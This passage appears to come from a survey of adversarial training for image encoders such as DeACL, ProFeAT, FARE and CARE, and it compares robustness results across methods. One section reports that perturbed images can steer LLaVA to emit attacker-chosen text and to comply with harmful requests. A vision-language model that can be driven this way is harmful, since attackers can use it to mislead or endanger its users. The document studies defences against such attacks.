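DeACL gains little from a larger network. On CIFAR-100, replacing the ResNet-18 with a WideResNet-34-10, which has four times as many parameters, raised its clean accuracy from 51.53% to 52.92% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 21.91% to 23.82%. Supervised TRADES training of the larger network gave 59.87% clean accuracy and 25.72% under AutoAttack.

Addepalli and colleagues attribute the problem to the student copying the teacher's representation. The teacher learned to tell photographs apart, so most of its representation serves that task, and the features that separate classes may make up only a small part of it. A loss that rewards overall similarity favors whatever dominates the teacher's vector, so the student can match the teacher closely and still lose the features that a classifier needs. A larger student has more capacity to overfit to the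 teacher in this way.

They first tested the idea without attacks. A student with a cosine similarity of 0.94 to its self-supervised teacher had a probe accuracy of 64.90%, six points below the teacher's 70.85%. When the teacher had trained on labels, the student was less than half a point below its teacher. Adding a projection head to the student, and comparing only the head's output with the teacher, raised the student's accuracy to 73.14%, above its teacher's. The similarity between the two encoders' own representations fell to 0.19, because the student's representation no longer had to match the teacher's directly.

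The next experiment added attacks. The table shows probe accuracy (%) on CIFAR-100 for the WideResNet-34-10. Robust accuracy is accuracy under GAMA, an attack that gives results close to AutoAttack's but runs much faster.

| Teacher | Projection head | Teacher's clean / robust accuracy | Student's clean / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, no attacks | No | 70.85 / 0 | 50.71 / 24.63 |
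| Self-supervised, no attacks | Yes | 70.85 / 0 | 57.51 / 24.10 |
| Supervised, TRADES | No | 59.88 / 25.89 | 54.86 / 27.17 |

The head adds almost seven points of clean accuracy and no robustness. The robust teacher improves both measures, although its own clean accuracy is 11 points lower than the self-supervised teacher's. So what the teacher has learned matters more than its clean accuracy. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), which studies training for certified robustness, likewise concludes that the teacher must be robust for distillation to work well.

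A robust teacher does not solve the problem of training without labels, however, because the teacher itself must be trained. TRADES needs labels, and single-stage contrastive training without labels brings back the computation that DeACL was meant to avoid.

### ProFeAT

ProFeAT therefore keeps the fragile teacher and limits how closely the student has to follow it. It reuses SimCLR's projection head, placing a frozen copy on both the teacher and the student. Writing $T$ for the teacher, $S$ for the student and $p$ for the frozen head, the loss is the average of two parts:

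$$L_{features} = -\cos(T(x), S(x)) - \beta \cos(S(x), S(x'))$$

$$L_{projected} = -\cos(p(T(x)), p(S(x))) - \beta \cos(p(S(x)), p(S(x')))$$

with $\beta = 8$. In principle, the match with the teacher belongs after the head, where it constrains the student less, and steadiness under attack belongs before it, because downstream classifiers receive $S(x)$. But applying each term only in its natural place failed. Clean accuracy was 59.72% and robust accuracy 1.38%, and raising $\beta$ to 100 made the representations collapse.

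Cosine similarity may explain part of this failure. The vectors $(10, 0.1)$ and $(10, -0.1)$ have a similarity of 0.9998, so a steadiness penalty would be close to zero for an attack that turned one into the other. But if a layer then subtracts the shared 10, the resulting vectors point in opposite directions. Applying both terms in both places rules out some of these cases.

The attack also uses both places. It looks for the $x'$ within the budget that minimises

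$$\cos(p(T(x)), p(S(x'))) + \cos(S(x), S(x'))$$

so it pushes the student away from the teacher after the head and away from its own clean representation before it. The exact form matters little. Across seven other versions of the attack, clean accuracy stayed between 60.7% and 62.0% and robust accuracy between 26.6% and 27.4%.

ProFeAT's last change is to augment the student's images with AutoAugment, which makes stronger colour and shape changes than the usual cropping, while the teacher receives mild crops. The table shows each change's contribution on CIFAR-100, again with a WideResNet-34-10 and GAMA. The first row is DeACL in a slightly different set-up from the earlier experiment.

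| Frozen head and double loss | New augmentation | New attack | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 52.90 | 24.66 |
| Yes | No | No | 57.66 | 25.04 |
| No | Yes | No | 52.83 | 27.13 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 55.35 | 27.86 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 62.01 | 26.89 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 61.05 | 27.41 |

The head accounts for most of the clean accuracy and the augmentation for most of the robustness. The split between mild and strong augmentation matters little, since using AutoAugment for the teacher as well gave 60.76% clean and 27.21% robust accuracy. The head does not need to be frozen. A randomly initialised head trained with the student, with none on the teacher, gave 63.07% and 26.57%, two points better on clean images and slightly worse under attack. The head does need to be non-linear, as a single linear layer brought no gain.

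ProFeAT's advantage over DeACL depends on network size. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, DeACL with the same teacher was about one point more robust than ProFeAT under AutoAttack (48.15% against 47.02%), but ProFeAT was 1.6 points more accurate on clean images. This also helps explain DeACL's finding that a projection head hurts, which came from the small network.

### Later work

Later work has changed which part is frozen or how closely the student must follow the teacher. *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration* (2025) reverses ProFeAT's arrangement by freezing the encoder and training only the projection heads, so that attacked inputs map close to their clean representations. *LORE* (Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues, 2025) treats closeness to the clean representation as a constraint during fine-tuning, instead of one term in a weighted sum. Both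 adapt existing large encoders, as FARE does.

*Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos, 2026) applies the two-encoder design to ordinary image distortions. The teacher receives the clean image and the student receives a distorted version. The student is trained to match the teacher's overall representation, patch features and attention maps. Unlike attacks, these distortions are not adapted to the network, so robustness to them does not imply adversarial robustness.

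*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* keeps two adversarially fine-tuned encoders alongside its branch for clean images, instead of compressing everything into one student. For each input, it relies on the more confident branch. The method requires labels, and it runs three encoders at test time. It also assumes that the attacker works from the public encoder, which is a weaker threat than the full access that attackers have in the DeACL and ProFeAT tests.

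Some recent work still uses single-stage training. *ASTrA* (Chhipa et al., 2025) learns its attack strategy by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the contrastive loss, and reports better results than earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. The learned attack can also replace the fixed attack in other self-supervised methods.

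## Adversarial fine-tuning of large pre-trained encoders

DeACL and ProFeAT first train a clean teacher, but a public encoder can take its place. CLIP's image encoder is one of the most widely reused. It was trained for 32 epochs on 400 million image-caption pairs, and repeating that with a ten-step attack in every update would take roughly eleven times the computation. Adversarial fine-tuning instead starts from the pre-trained weights and trains briefly on attacked images.

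CLIP can classify images without a probe. The user writes a caption such as "A photo of a dog" for each class, and the text encoder turns each caption into a vector. CLIP then predicts the class whose caption vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled images. It is as vulnerable to attack as a probe on an undefended encoder. Across 13 datasets, CLIP's large vision transformer, ViT-L/14, averages 73.1% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack at 2/255.

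### FARE

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced FARE, a label-free method for fine-tuning such an encoder. Write $f_0$ for the original encoder, which stays frozen, and $f$ for the copy in training. The loss for an image $x$ is

$$L_{FARE}(f, x) = \max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \|f(z) - f_0(x)\|_2^2$$

The attack is instance-wise, and the loss uses no labels, captions or other images. PGD takes ten steps of size 1/255 to move the fine-tuned encoder's representation of the attacked image as far as possible from the original encoder's representation of the clean image. Training then updates the fine-tuned encoder to bring the two representations closer together. The fine-tuned encoder starts as a copy of the original, so the attack needs a random start.

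DeACL uses separate loss terms for clean and attacked images, but FARE uses only one. FARE's loss is a maximum over all images within the perturbation budget, including the clean image, so it is never smaller than $\|f(x) - f_0(x)\|^2$. A low loss therefore keeps the representations of both clean and attacked images close to the original representation. Schlarmann and colleagues trained for two epochs on ImageNet without its labels, using about 0.2% of the computation needed to train CLIP.

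### Why existing systems keep working

Developers have built many systems around the vectors that CLIP produces. If a robust encoder arranged its representations differently, they would have to retrain the components that use them. FARE uses the original vectors as its targets, so a user can swap the encoder without changing the rest of the system.

Schlarmann and colleagues proved a bound for zero-shot classification. For any caption $t$ with text vector $g(t)$,

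$$|\cos(f(x), g(t)) - \cos(f_0(x), g(t))| \le \min\left(\frac{2}{\|f_0(x)\|}, \frac{2}{\|f(x)\|}\right) \|f(x) - f_0(x)\|$$

If the original vector has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.5, its similarity to any caption changes by at most 0.1, even if the caption contains a class name that nobody considered during training.

The proof uses only the distance between two vectors, so the inequality also holds when an attacked image $z$ replaces $x$ in $f(x)$. In the same example, if no attack can move the representation more than 0.5 from the original, no attack can change a prediction whose class leads the others by more than 0.2 in cosine similarity. However, PGD cannot certify that 0.5 limit.

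Vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a language model, use CLIP's vectors without rescaling them, so the vectors' length matters as well as their direction. FARE's squared-distance loss preserves both. But LLaVA, one such model, uses the second-last layer's outputs for all the image patches, while FARE's loss covers only the class token. The bound therefore doesn't apply to LLaVA, and the evidence that FARE's encoder can replace the original one in that model is experimental. Including all the tokens in the loss brought no improvement.

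TeCoA, an earlier method by Mao and colleagues (2023), needs class names. Its attack raises the cross-entropy loss over the cosine similarities between an image and the captions for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and training lowers that loss. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that the loss constrains an image's embedding only relative to those 1,000 captions, so its similarities to other class names can drift. They also note that the loss ignores the embedding's length, which can change arbitrarily.

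### Accuracy at each training budget

Schlarmann and colleagues trained TeCoA and FARE encoders at perturbation budgets of 2/255 and 4/255 and tested each at both, using the first two attacks of AutoAttack. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ViT-L/14. The last three columns are averages over the 13 datasets other than ImageNet.

| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Others, clean | Others, 2/255 | Others, 4/255 |
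|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 80.2 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 74.2 | 46.1 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

TeCoA does much better than FARE on ImageNet, whose labels it was trained on. On the other datasets, FARE has about seven points higher clean accuracy at either training budget. The two methods have similar robustness there, except that FARE trained at 2/255 is less robust to the larger attack.

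FARE's half-point lead at 4/255 on the other datasets comes from one of them, PCAM, which has two classes of medical image. The original CLIP scores only 52.0% on PCAM, barely better than guessing. Under attack, FARE scores 50.2% and TeCoA 44.0%. Without PCAM, the averages are 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA.

The drop in clean accuracy varies widely across datasets. With FARE trained at 2/255, accuracy fell by less than a point on ImageNet and by seven points on classifying car models. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, it fell from 62.6% to 25.4%. FARE's training loss preserves the original representations only on the images used in training, and ImageNet's photographs look little like satellite images. A publisher who expects unusual inputs could add such images to the fine-tuning set, since FARE needs no labels.

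A lower learning rate also preserves more of the original encoder's clean accuracy on the other datasets. On the smaller ViT-B/32, trained at 4/255, raising the learning rate tenfold increased ImageNet accuracy under attack at 4/255 from 14.8% to 20.2%, but lowered average clean accuracy on the other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%. Replacing the squared distance with the sum of absolute differences changed no result by more than about half a point.

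### Inside vision-language models

Schlarmann and colleagues then replaced the encoder in LLaVA-1.5 7B without retraining anything else. They scored the model's captions for COCO photographs with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions and can exceed 100. They scored its answers to questions about images (VQAv2) by percentage accuracy. The attack adapts to the whole system and is designed to make the output wrong.

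| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, 2/255 | Captions, 4/255 | Answers, clean | Answers, 2/255 | Answers, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
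| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

FARE trained at 2/255 keeps about 95% of the clean caption score. TeCoA loses more on clean images at both training budgets, as expected if its vectors have drifted from those LLaVA was trained to use. Protection is still partial, since even the encoder trained at 4/255 loses well over half its caption score under attack at that budget.

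The fine-tuned encoders did much better at stopping an attacker who wants one exact output, such as a sentence telling the user to sell their stocks. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six target strings on 25 images each, using 10,000 attack steps because 500 steps succeeded much less often. All 150 attempts succeeded against the original CLIP at both budgets. With an attack budget of 4/255, three succeeded against FARE trained at 2/255 and none against FARE trained at 4/255. Zero successes in 150 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

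The experiments also show that an attack on one model can transfer to another that shares its public encoder. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use different language models but the same CLIP encoder, and images that Schlarmann and colleagues had perturbed to fool OpenFlamingo cut LLaVA's caption score to 25.5. When LLaVA used a FARE encoder trained at 4/255 instead, it scored 108.8 on the same images. The attacker did not know about the replacement encoder, so the result shows protection only against images made for the original one.

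FARE lowered LLaVA's score on a test for hallucinated objects from 84.5 to 80.8 when trained at 2/255 and to 76.3 when trained at 4/255. Attacked images can also make a vision-language model comply with harmful requests. At an attack budget of 64/255, LLaVA complied with 36 of 40 such requests with the original CLIP and 23 with FARE. With clean images, it complied with 12 and 13, respectively. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it may overstate FARE's robustness.

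### Returning to image-caption pairs

FARE discards the text, and TeCoA reduces it to class names. AdvFLYP, the method of Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, goes back to the loss that trained CLIP. They sampled one million image-caption pairs from a public web collection, froze the text encoder and fine-tuned the image encoder on attacked images. For a batch of $N$ pairs, with $s_{ij}$ the cosine similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, the loss is

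$$L = -\frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}} \right]$$

This is a batch attack because it chooses all the perturbations $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_N$ together to raise $L$. However, the images affect one another only through the second half of the loss. The first term matches image $i$ to its caption among all the captions in the batch. The captions are fixed, so this term depends on $\delta_i$ alone. The second term matches caption $i$ to its image among all the images in the batch, so it depends on every perturbation. For example, perturbing image 2 to resemble the caption of image 1 raises the loss for that caption by an amount that depends on how the attack has already changed image 1.

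Xing and colleagues use two PGD steps of 1/255, so only the second step can respond to the perturbations of the other images. They did not compare this joint attack with one that perturbs each image separately, so its value is unknown.

The full version adds two kinds of penalty. The first compares how the encoder matches attacked images to captions with how it matches the clean images, and with how the original CLIP matches the same attacked images. The second makes the same two comparisons on the representations. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over 14 datasets for ViT-B/32, with AutoAttack at 1/255. All the fine-tuned encoders were also trained at 1/255.

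| Method | Fine-tuning data | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | None | 62.03 | 0.05 |
| FARE | ImageNet, no labels | 59.45 | 20.97 |
| TeCoA | ImageNet with labels | 51.35 | 32.17 |
| Contrastive loss with class-name captions | ImageNet with labels | 51.66 | 31.23 |
| AdvFLYP | Web images and captions | 54.27 | 34.94 |
| AdvFLYP with both penalties | Web images and captions | 55.84 | 37.74 |

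The contrastive loss alone does not explain the gain, because on ImageNet, with a fixed caption for each class, training with it gave slightly less robustness than TeCoA. One reason is false negatives, since several images in a batch can share a class and so a caption. Using a vision-language model to write richer captions for the ImageNet photographs gave more robustness than earlier methods, but less than the web data did. The variety of the images and captions seems to matter more than the form of the loss.

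The penalty on caption matches raised robust accuracy from 34.94% to 37.40% and slightly lowered clean accuracy. The penalty on representations barely changed robust accuracy but raised clean accuracy from 54.27% to 57.50%, which agrees with FARE's result that staying near a clean representation preserves an encoder's usefulness. Fine-tuning the text encoder as well lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

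Batch size also matters, as expected for a contrastive method. Batches smaller than 256 gave poor results, while batches of 512 and 1,024 improved clean accuracy but reduced robustness. Xing and colleagues suggest that perturbations are harder to optimise together in a larger batch, which makes the attacked images less difficult. An attack with more steps would test this.

The robustness does not extend far beyond the training budget. Under AutoAttack, the full version's accuracy fell to 20.35% at 2/255 and 3.98% at 4/255, compared with 16.57% and 2.49% for TeCoA. FARE did poorly at 1/255, although it nearly tied with TeCoA on the datasets that Schlarmann and colleagues used. This difference is most likely due to the weaker training attack, which used two steps at 1/255, whereas FARE normally uses ten steps and a larger budget.

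### Are attacks on a single caption too weak?

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) proposed SAFT in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* to address a weakness in attacks that target a short caption. They perturbed photographs from six animal classes to lower their similarity to "A photo of a" followed by the class name. This similarity fell for every image, but similarity to richer descriptions written by a language model fell for only 64.8% of them. When the measure also compared parts of the image with the descriptions, similarity fell for 28.6%.

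SAFT therefore attacks the average similarity to several descriptions. A language model answers a question such as "What does a platypus look like?", and a filter keeps the five answers closest to the class name, to remove invented details. With $t_1, \dots, t_M$ the text vectors of the descriptions for the correct class, the attack maximises

$$-\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \cos(f(x + \delta), t_m)$$

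If all the vectors have length one, the average equals the dot product between the image's vector and the mean of the description vectors. The attack therefore has one target per class rather than five, and the improvement has to come from the mean summarizing the class better than a single caption does. The formula includes no other classes, so on its own it would push an image away from its class without pulling it towards another. The experiments combine the descriptions with the loss of TGA-ZSR, an earlier label-based method that uses text to guide where the encoder attends.

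The comparison with TGA-ZSR uses ViT-B/32 fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, with a budget of 1/255. The table gives average accuracy (%) over 15 other datasets.

| Method | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini-Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGA-ZSR | 54.58 | 31.50 | 29.94 | 28.89 |
| SAFT | 55.27 | 35.35 | 37.45 | 30.06 |

SAFT gains 7.5 points under the Carlini-Wagner attack but only 1.2 under AutoAttack, the strongest of the three. SAFT's robust accuracy under PGD varied by about one point across three runs, so the 1.2-point gain is hard to distinguish from chance. The evidence that richer descriptions make the encoder much more robust therefore comes mainly from the weaker attacks.

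The baseline is also in doubt. Xing and colleagues trained TGA-ZSR on ImageNet and found 37.93% accuracy under PGD but 0.07% under AutoAttack, whereas Zhang and colleagues report 28.89% for their Tiny ImageNet version. A drop that large normally means that PGD missed successful attacks. Because SAFT uses TGA-ZSR's loss, it would be worth testing both groups' encoders with the same AutoAttack code.

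On the larger ViT-L/14, SAFT's reported average accuracy under 100-step PGD is 53.52%, against 43.51% for FARE. Three of SAFT's robust accuracies are identical to its clean accuracies, which looks like a copying error. On the 12 unaffected datasets, the averages are 49.0% for SAFT and 37.9% for FARE. SAFT's advantage is still large, but it uses labels and FARE does not. Nobody reports AutoAttack results for this pair. SAFT also takes 40% more time per epoch than TGA-ZSR and uses nearly twice the memory.

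### Merging a TeCoA encoder with a FARE encoder

TeCoA does better on the classes it trained on, while FARE keeps more accuracy elsewhere. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (Nguyen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines them in CARE, which trains one encoder of each kind side by side and merges their weights into a third. Averaging two networks fails if their weights have drifted apart, so each encoder also learns from the other.

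Let $f_A$ be the TeCoA-style encoder and $f_I$ the FARE-style one, and let $z_A$ and $z_I$ be their similarities to the class captions. Each encoder has its own attacked image, $x_A$ or $x_I$. The losses are

$$L_A = \mathrm{CE}(z_A(x_A), y) - \cos(f_A(x), f_I(x))$$

$$L_I = \|f_I(x_I) - f_0(x)\|_2^2 - \cos(z_I(x), z_A(x))$$

where $\mathrm{CE}$ is cross-entropy with the correct label $y$. The first part of each loss is the method's own, and the second makes the encoders agree on clean images. Both attacks begin with the same five PGD steps, which lower the similarity between clean and attacked outputs of both encoders. Five more steps then raise each encoder's own loss.

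After every update, the merged weights move slightly towards the average of the two encoders:

$$\theta \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta + 0.001 \cdot \frac{\theta_A + \theta_I}{2}$$

The result is roughly an average over the last thousand updates. A user runs only the merged encoder, so only training needs the extra computation. The table gives accuracy (%) on clean images and under attack at 4/255 for ViT-L/14 encoders trained at 4/255.

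| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | 13 others, clean | 13 others, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA alone | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 31.9 |
| FARE alone | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 32.4 |
| CARE's TeCoA-style encoder | 77.3 | 49.4 | 50.5 | 28.4 |
| CARE's FARE-style encoder | 73.1 | 37.6 | 61.4 | 33.3 |
| CARE, merged | 78.1 | 47.1 | 62.2 | 34.5 |

The merged encoder has higher clean accuracy than either of its parts and is more robust than both on the 13 other datasets. CARE leads FARE by 2.1 points on those datasets, and by 3.5 points when PCAM is excluded, because FARE gains on PCAM from scoring at chance level.

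Part of the advantage may come from the training settings. The figures for TeCoA and FARE alone exactly match those of Schlarmann and colleagues, while Nguyen and colleagues trained CARE with a learning rate five times as high. In the earlier experiment, a higher rate made FARE more robust on ImageNet. The comparison on ViT-B/32 is better controlled because Nguyen and colleagues retrained all the methods. They averaged the ImageNet score with the mean of the other 13 datasets. By this measure, CARE had 55.1% clean accuracy, against 50.1% for FARE, the next best. Under attack, CARE scored 25.5%, about the same as TeCoA (25.8%) and higher than FARE (21.3%), so its main gain over TeCoA was in clean accuracy.

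As LLaVA's vision encoder, CARE trained at 4/255 answered 46.3% of the VQAv2 questions correctly under attack at 2/255, compared with 40.7% for FARE, but lost two points on clean images. Caption scores were close. Because CARE uses labels, its results are evidence that class names and FARE's label-free loss complement each other.

### Testing a claim of no lost accuracy

Every method so far loses some clean accuracy on some datasets. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) presents its three-encoder defence, ZePAD, as an exception. The user trains the clean encoder on local images and fine-tunes the other two on attacked images with the loss

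$$L = L_c + \lambda L_f$$

with $\lambda = 20$. The first part, $L_c$, is cross-entropy on attacked images. The second, $L_f$, compares the distances between pairs of clean images with the distances between their attacked versions, and is low when the attack leaves the arrangement of the images unchanged. The second part does much of the work. For a BYOL encoder on CIFAR-10, lowering $\lambda$ from 20 to 1 cut robust accuracy from 80.18% to 41.29%, while clean accuracy fell by half a point.

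Each encoder has its own classifier, and the defence averages the classifiers' predictions, giving more weight to the more confident ones. If $m_i$ is the highest class probability from classifier $i$, its weight before normalisation is $m_i e^{3(m_i - 0.5)}$. When one classifier is 90% confident and the other two are 50% confident, the first gets about 75% of the total weight.

The clean results come from ResNet-18 encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10 with 11 methods. The table gives the average change in clean accuracy, in percentage points, first against a single undefended encoder and then against a stronger baseline that appears to combine two encoders.

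| Downstream images | Against one undefended encoder | Against two |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +0.23 | −1.94 |
| STL-10 | −0.12 | −0.64 |
| ImageNet20 | +10.32 | −0.48 |
| Animals | +9.62 | +5.01 |
| Traffic signs | +15.34 | +10.65 |
| House numbers | +28.19 | +21.01 |

These results contradict the claim of no loss in clean accuracy. Compared with one undefended encoder, four of the 11 encoders lost clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and six lost it on STL-10, by up to 3.8 points. Compared with two undefended encoders, all ten combinations lost accuracy on CIFAR-10, the worst by 6.25 points.

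The large gains occur where the downstream images differ most from CIFAR-10. An encoder trained locally on house numbers classifies them better than one trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, with or without an attack. On animal photographs, clean accuracy was 85.01% for one public encoder, 90.84% for the three encoders without adversarial fine-tuning, and 91.66% for the full defence. Most of the improvement therefore came from the added encoders. Adversarial fine-tuning did not reduce clean accuracy in this case, which is the best support for the claim.

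The robustness figures are also hard to compare with those for CLIP. The attack, AdvEncoder, adds a single pattern to every image, with a budget of 10/255, and average accuracy against it on CIFAR-10 rose from 22.41% to 78.27%. FARE and CARE were tested against much stronger attackers, who had the final weights and computed a separate perturbation for each image.

### The DINO family

FARE's loss uses no text, so in principle one could also apply it to encoders trained only on images, such as DINOv2 and DINOv3. A linear probe would measure the result, because these encoders can't match images to captions. Schlarmann and colleagues tested only CLIP, and they propose extending the method to other models whose representations link modalities, such as images and text.

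Far fewer results have been published for the two newer DINO models than for CLIP. The clearest is still from Pulfer and colleagues, who in 2025 used robustness tokens to reach 50.0% accuracy on ImageNet under PGD with the base-sized DINOv2, against an attacker who did not know the tokens.

The encoder labelled DINO in ZePAD's experiments is a ResNet-18 trained on small images with the original DINO method, not a large transformer. The defence raised its CIFAR-10 accuracy under the universal pattern from 10.46% to 80.44% and its clean accuracy from 91.43% to 93.36%. These results provide little evidence about DINOv2 or DINOv3, which differ in size, training data and architecture.

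## Instance-wise and batch attacks compared on the same encoder

Petrov and Kwiatkowska changed only the attack, whereas comparisons of adversarial training methods usually also change the network, the schedule and the training loss. They fine-tuned three copies of one public encoder, MoCo v2, each with a different attack: a targeted distance attack, an untargeted distance attack, and a batch attack on MoCo's own contrastive loss. The copy trained with the batch attack was the most robust on their label-free measures, which they took as support for earlier work on batch attacks. However, their appendix shows that the images in a batch barely affect one another in this attack, so the experiment is better evidence about contrastive losses and distances than about batches.

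### Measuring robustness without labels

A labelled attack succeeds when the predicted class changes. Without labels there is no predicted class to check, and raw distances between representations are not comparable across encoders because their scales differ. Petrov and Kwiatkowska therefore compare how far an attack moves an image's representation with the distances between the representations of other images. Below, $d$ is Euclidean distance, $\hat{x}$ is an image after an untargeted attack, and $\hat{x}_{i \to j}$ is image $i$ after a targeted attack towards image $j$.

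- The universal quantile is the share of random image pairs that lie no farther apart than the attack has moved the image. Lower values mean more robustness.

$$P_{x',x''}\left[d(f(x'), f(x'')) \le d(f(\hat{x}), f(x))\right]$$

- The relative quantile is the share of the original distance to the target that remains after a targeted attack. Higher values mean more robustness.

$$\frac{d(f(\hat{x}_{i \to j}), f(x_j))}{d(f(x_i), f(x_j))}$$

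- Breakaway risk is the probability that an attacked image lies closer to a random other image than to its own clean version.

$$P_{x,x'}\left[d(f(\hat{x}), f(x')) < d(f(\hat{x}), f(x))\right]$$

- Nearest-neighbour accuracy is the share of attacked images whose closest clean image is still their own.
- Overlap risk involves two images, each attacked towards the other. Let $A$ be the distance from the clean representation of $x_i$ to that of the attacked $x_i$, and $B$ the distance from the same clean representation to that of the attacked $x_j$. The risk is the probability, over random pairs, that the attacked $x_j$ lands closer.

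$$P_{x_i,x_j}\left[B < A\right]$$

- The adversarial margin gives the size of that gap as a share of $C$, the distance between the two clean representations. It is negative when the two images overlap.

$$\frac{B - A}{C}$$

Suppose three images have representations at 0, 10 and 14 on a line, and an untargeted attack moves the first image to 6. The distances between the three clean pairs are 4, 10 and 14. Only one of these is less than the 6 units the image moved, so the universal quantile is 33%. The attacked image now has the wrong nearest neighbour, because one of the two other images is 4 away and its own clean version is 6 away.

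Suppose targeted attacks move the first image to 2 and the second to 9. The relative quantile for the first image is 80% and the margin is (9 − 2)/10, or 70%. If stronger attacks move them to 6 and 5, the margin is (5 − 6)/10, or −10%, and the two images overlap.

An encoder can have a low breakaway risk but also low nearest-neighbour accuracy, as ordinary MoCo v2 did. A breakaway risk of 0.25% means that about 25 of 10,000 images are closer, and one closer image is enough to make the nearest-neighbour match fail. Nearest-neighbour accuracy therefore falls as the reference set grows, so results from two studies are comparable only if both use the same images.

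The best encoder also depends on the measure. Among six self-supervised encoders without adversarial training, AMDIM had the lowest overlap risk (34.3%) but the highest breakaway risk (0.414%, against 0.039% for SimCLRv2). It was also the easiest to fool with a 50-step impersonation attack, with an impersonation rate of 91.0%. MoCo v2 had a far higher overlap risk (91.8%) but the lowest impersonation rate (76.4%). Overlap risk was therefore a poor predictor of how easily an encoder could be fooled once a classifier was attached.

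Later papers have used similar measures. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) divides the distance an attack moves a point by the median distance between clean points. It also counts how often the clean original is among the attacked point's ten nearest clean neighbours, a more lenient version of nearest-neighbour accuracy. But it computes both after compressing the representations to three dimensions, which may distort the distances. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) measures cosine similarity, Euclidean distance and a quantity called DivergenceRadius, but only for common image changes, leaving adversarial ones to future work.

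### Three attacks on MoCo v2

Petrov and Kwiatkowska took a ResNet-50 that had been trained for 200 epochs on ImageNet and trained it for ten more. At each step, they attacked one view of every image and gave the encoder both the clean view and the attacked copy. MoCo's contrastive loss then matched both, with equal weight, to the image's other clean view. The targeted attack used a view of a neighbouring image in the batch as its target.

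They measured clean accuracy with a linear probe on ImageNet. For the label-free measures, they attacked 1,000 photographs from PASS, a dataset of images without people, using an attack budget of 0.05 (about 13/255). All figures in the table are percentages, and the quantiles and margins are medians.

| Measure | Before | Targeted | Untargeted | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 67.4 | 60.2 | 59.9 | 57.2 |
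| Clean accuracy without high frequencies | 62.2 | 58.6 | 58.2 | 55.4 |
| Universal quantile, 50 steps | 99.9 | 75.4 | 30.4 | 3.4 |
| Relative quantile, 50 steps | 20.5 | 62.8 | 64.8 | 71.6 |
| Breakaway risk, 25 steps | 0.254 | 0.049 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy, 25 steps | 0.0 | 17.0 | 35.6 | 64.4 |
| Overlap risk, 10 steps | 91.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial margin, 10 steps | −16.5 | 61.5 | 67.5 | 76.0 |

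After only ten epochs, all three copies are much more robust than the original encoder. Removing the high frequencies from the test images lowered the original's accuracy by five points and that of the fine-tuned copies by less than two. Petrov and Kwiatkowska suggest that adversarial training made the encoder rely more on coarse features, which are harder to change with a small perturbation.

The untargeted copy has twice the nearest-neighbour accuracy of the targeted one and only 0.3 points less clean accuracy. It also resists targeted attacks slightly better, although it never trained on them. The untargeted copy probably does better overall because a target chosen by its place in the batch is usually an unrelated photograph, so the targeted attack pushes in a direction where the encoder is not especially weak.

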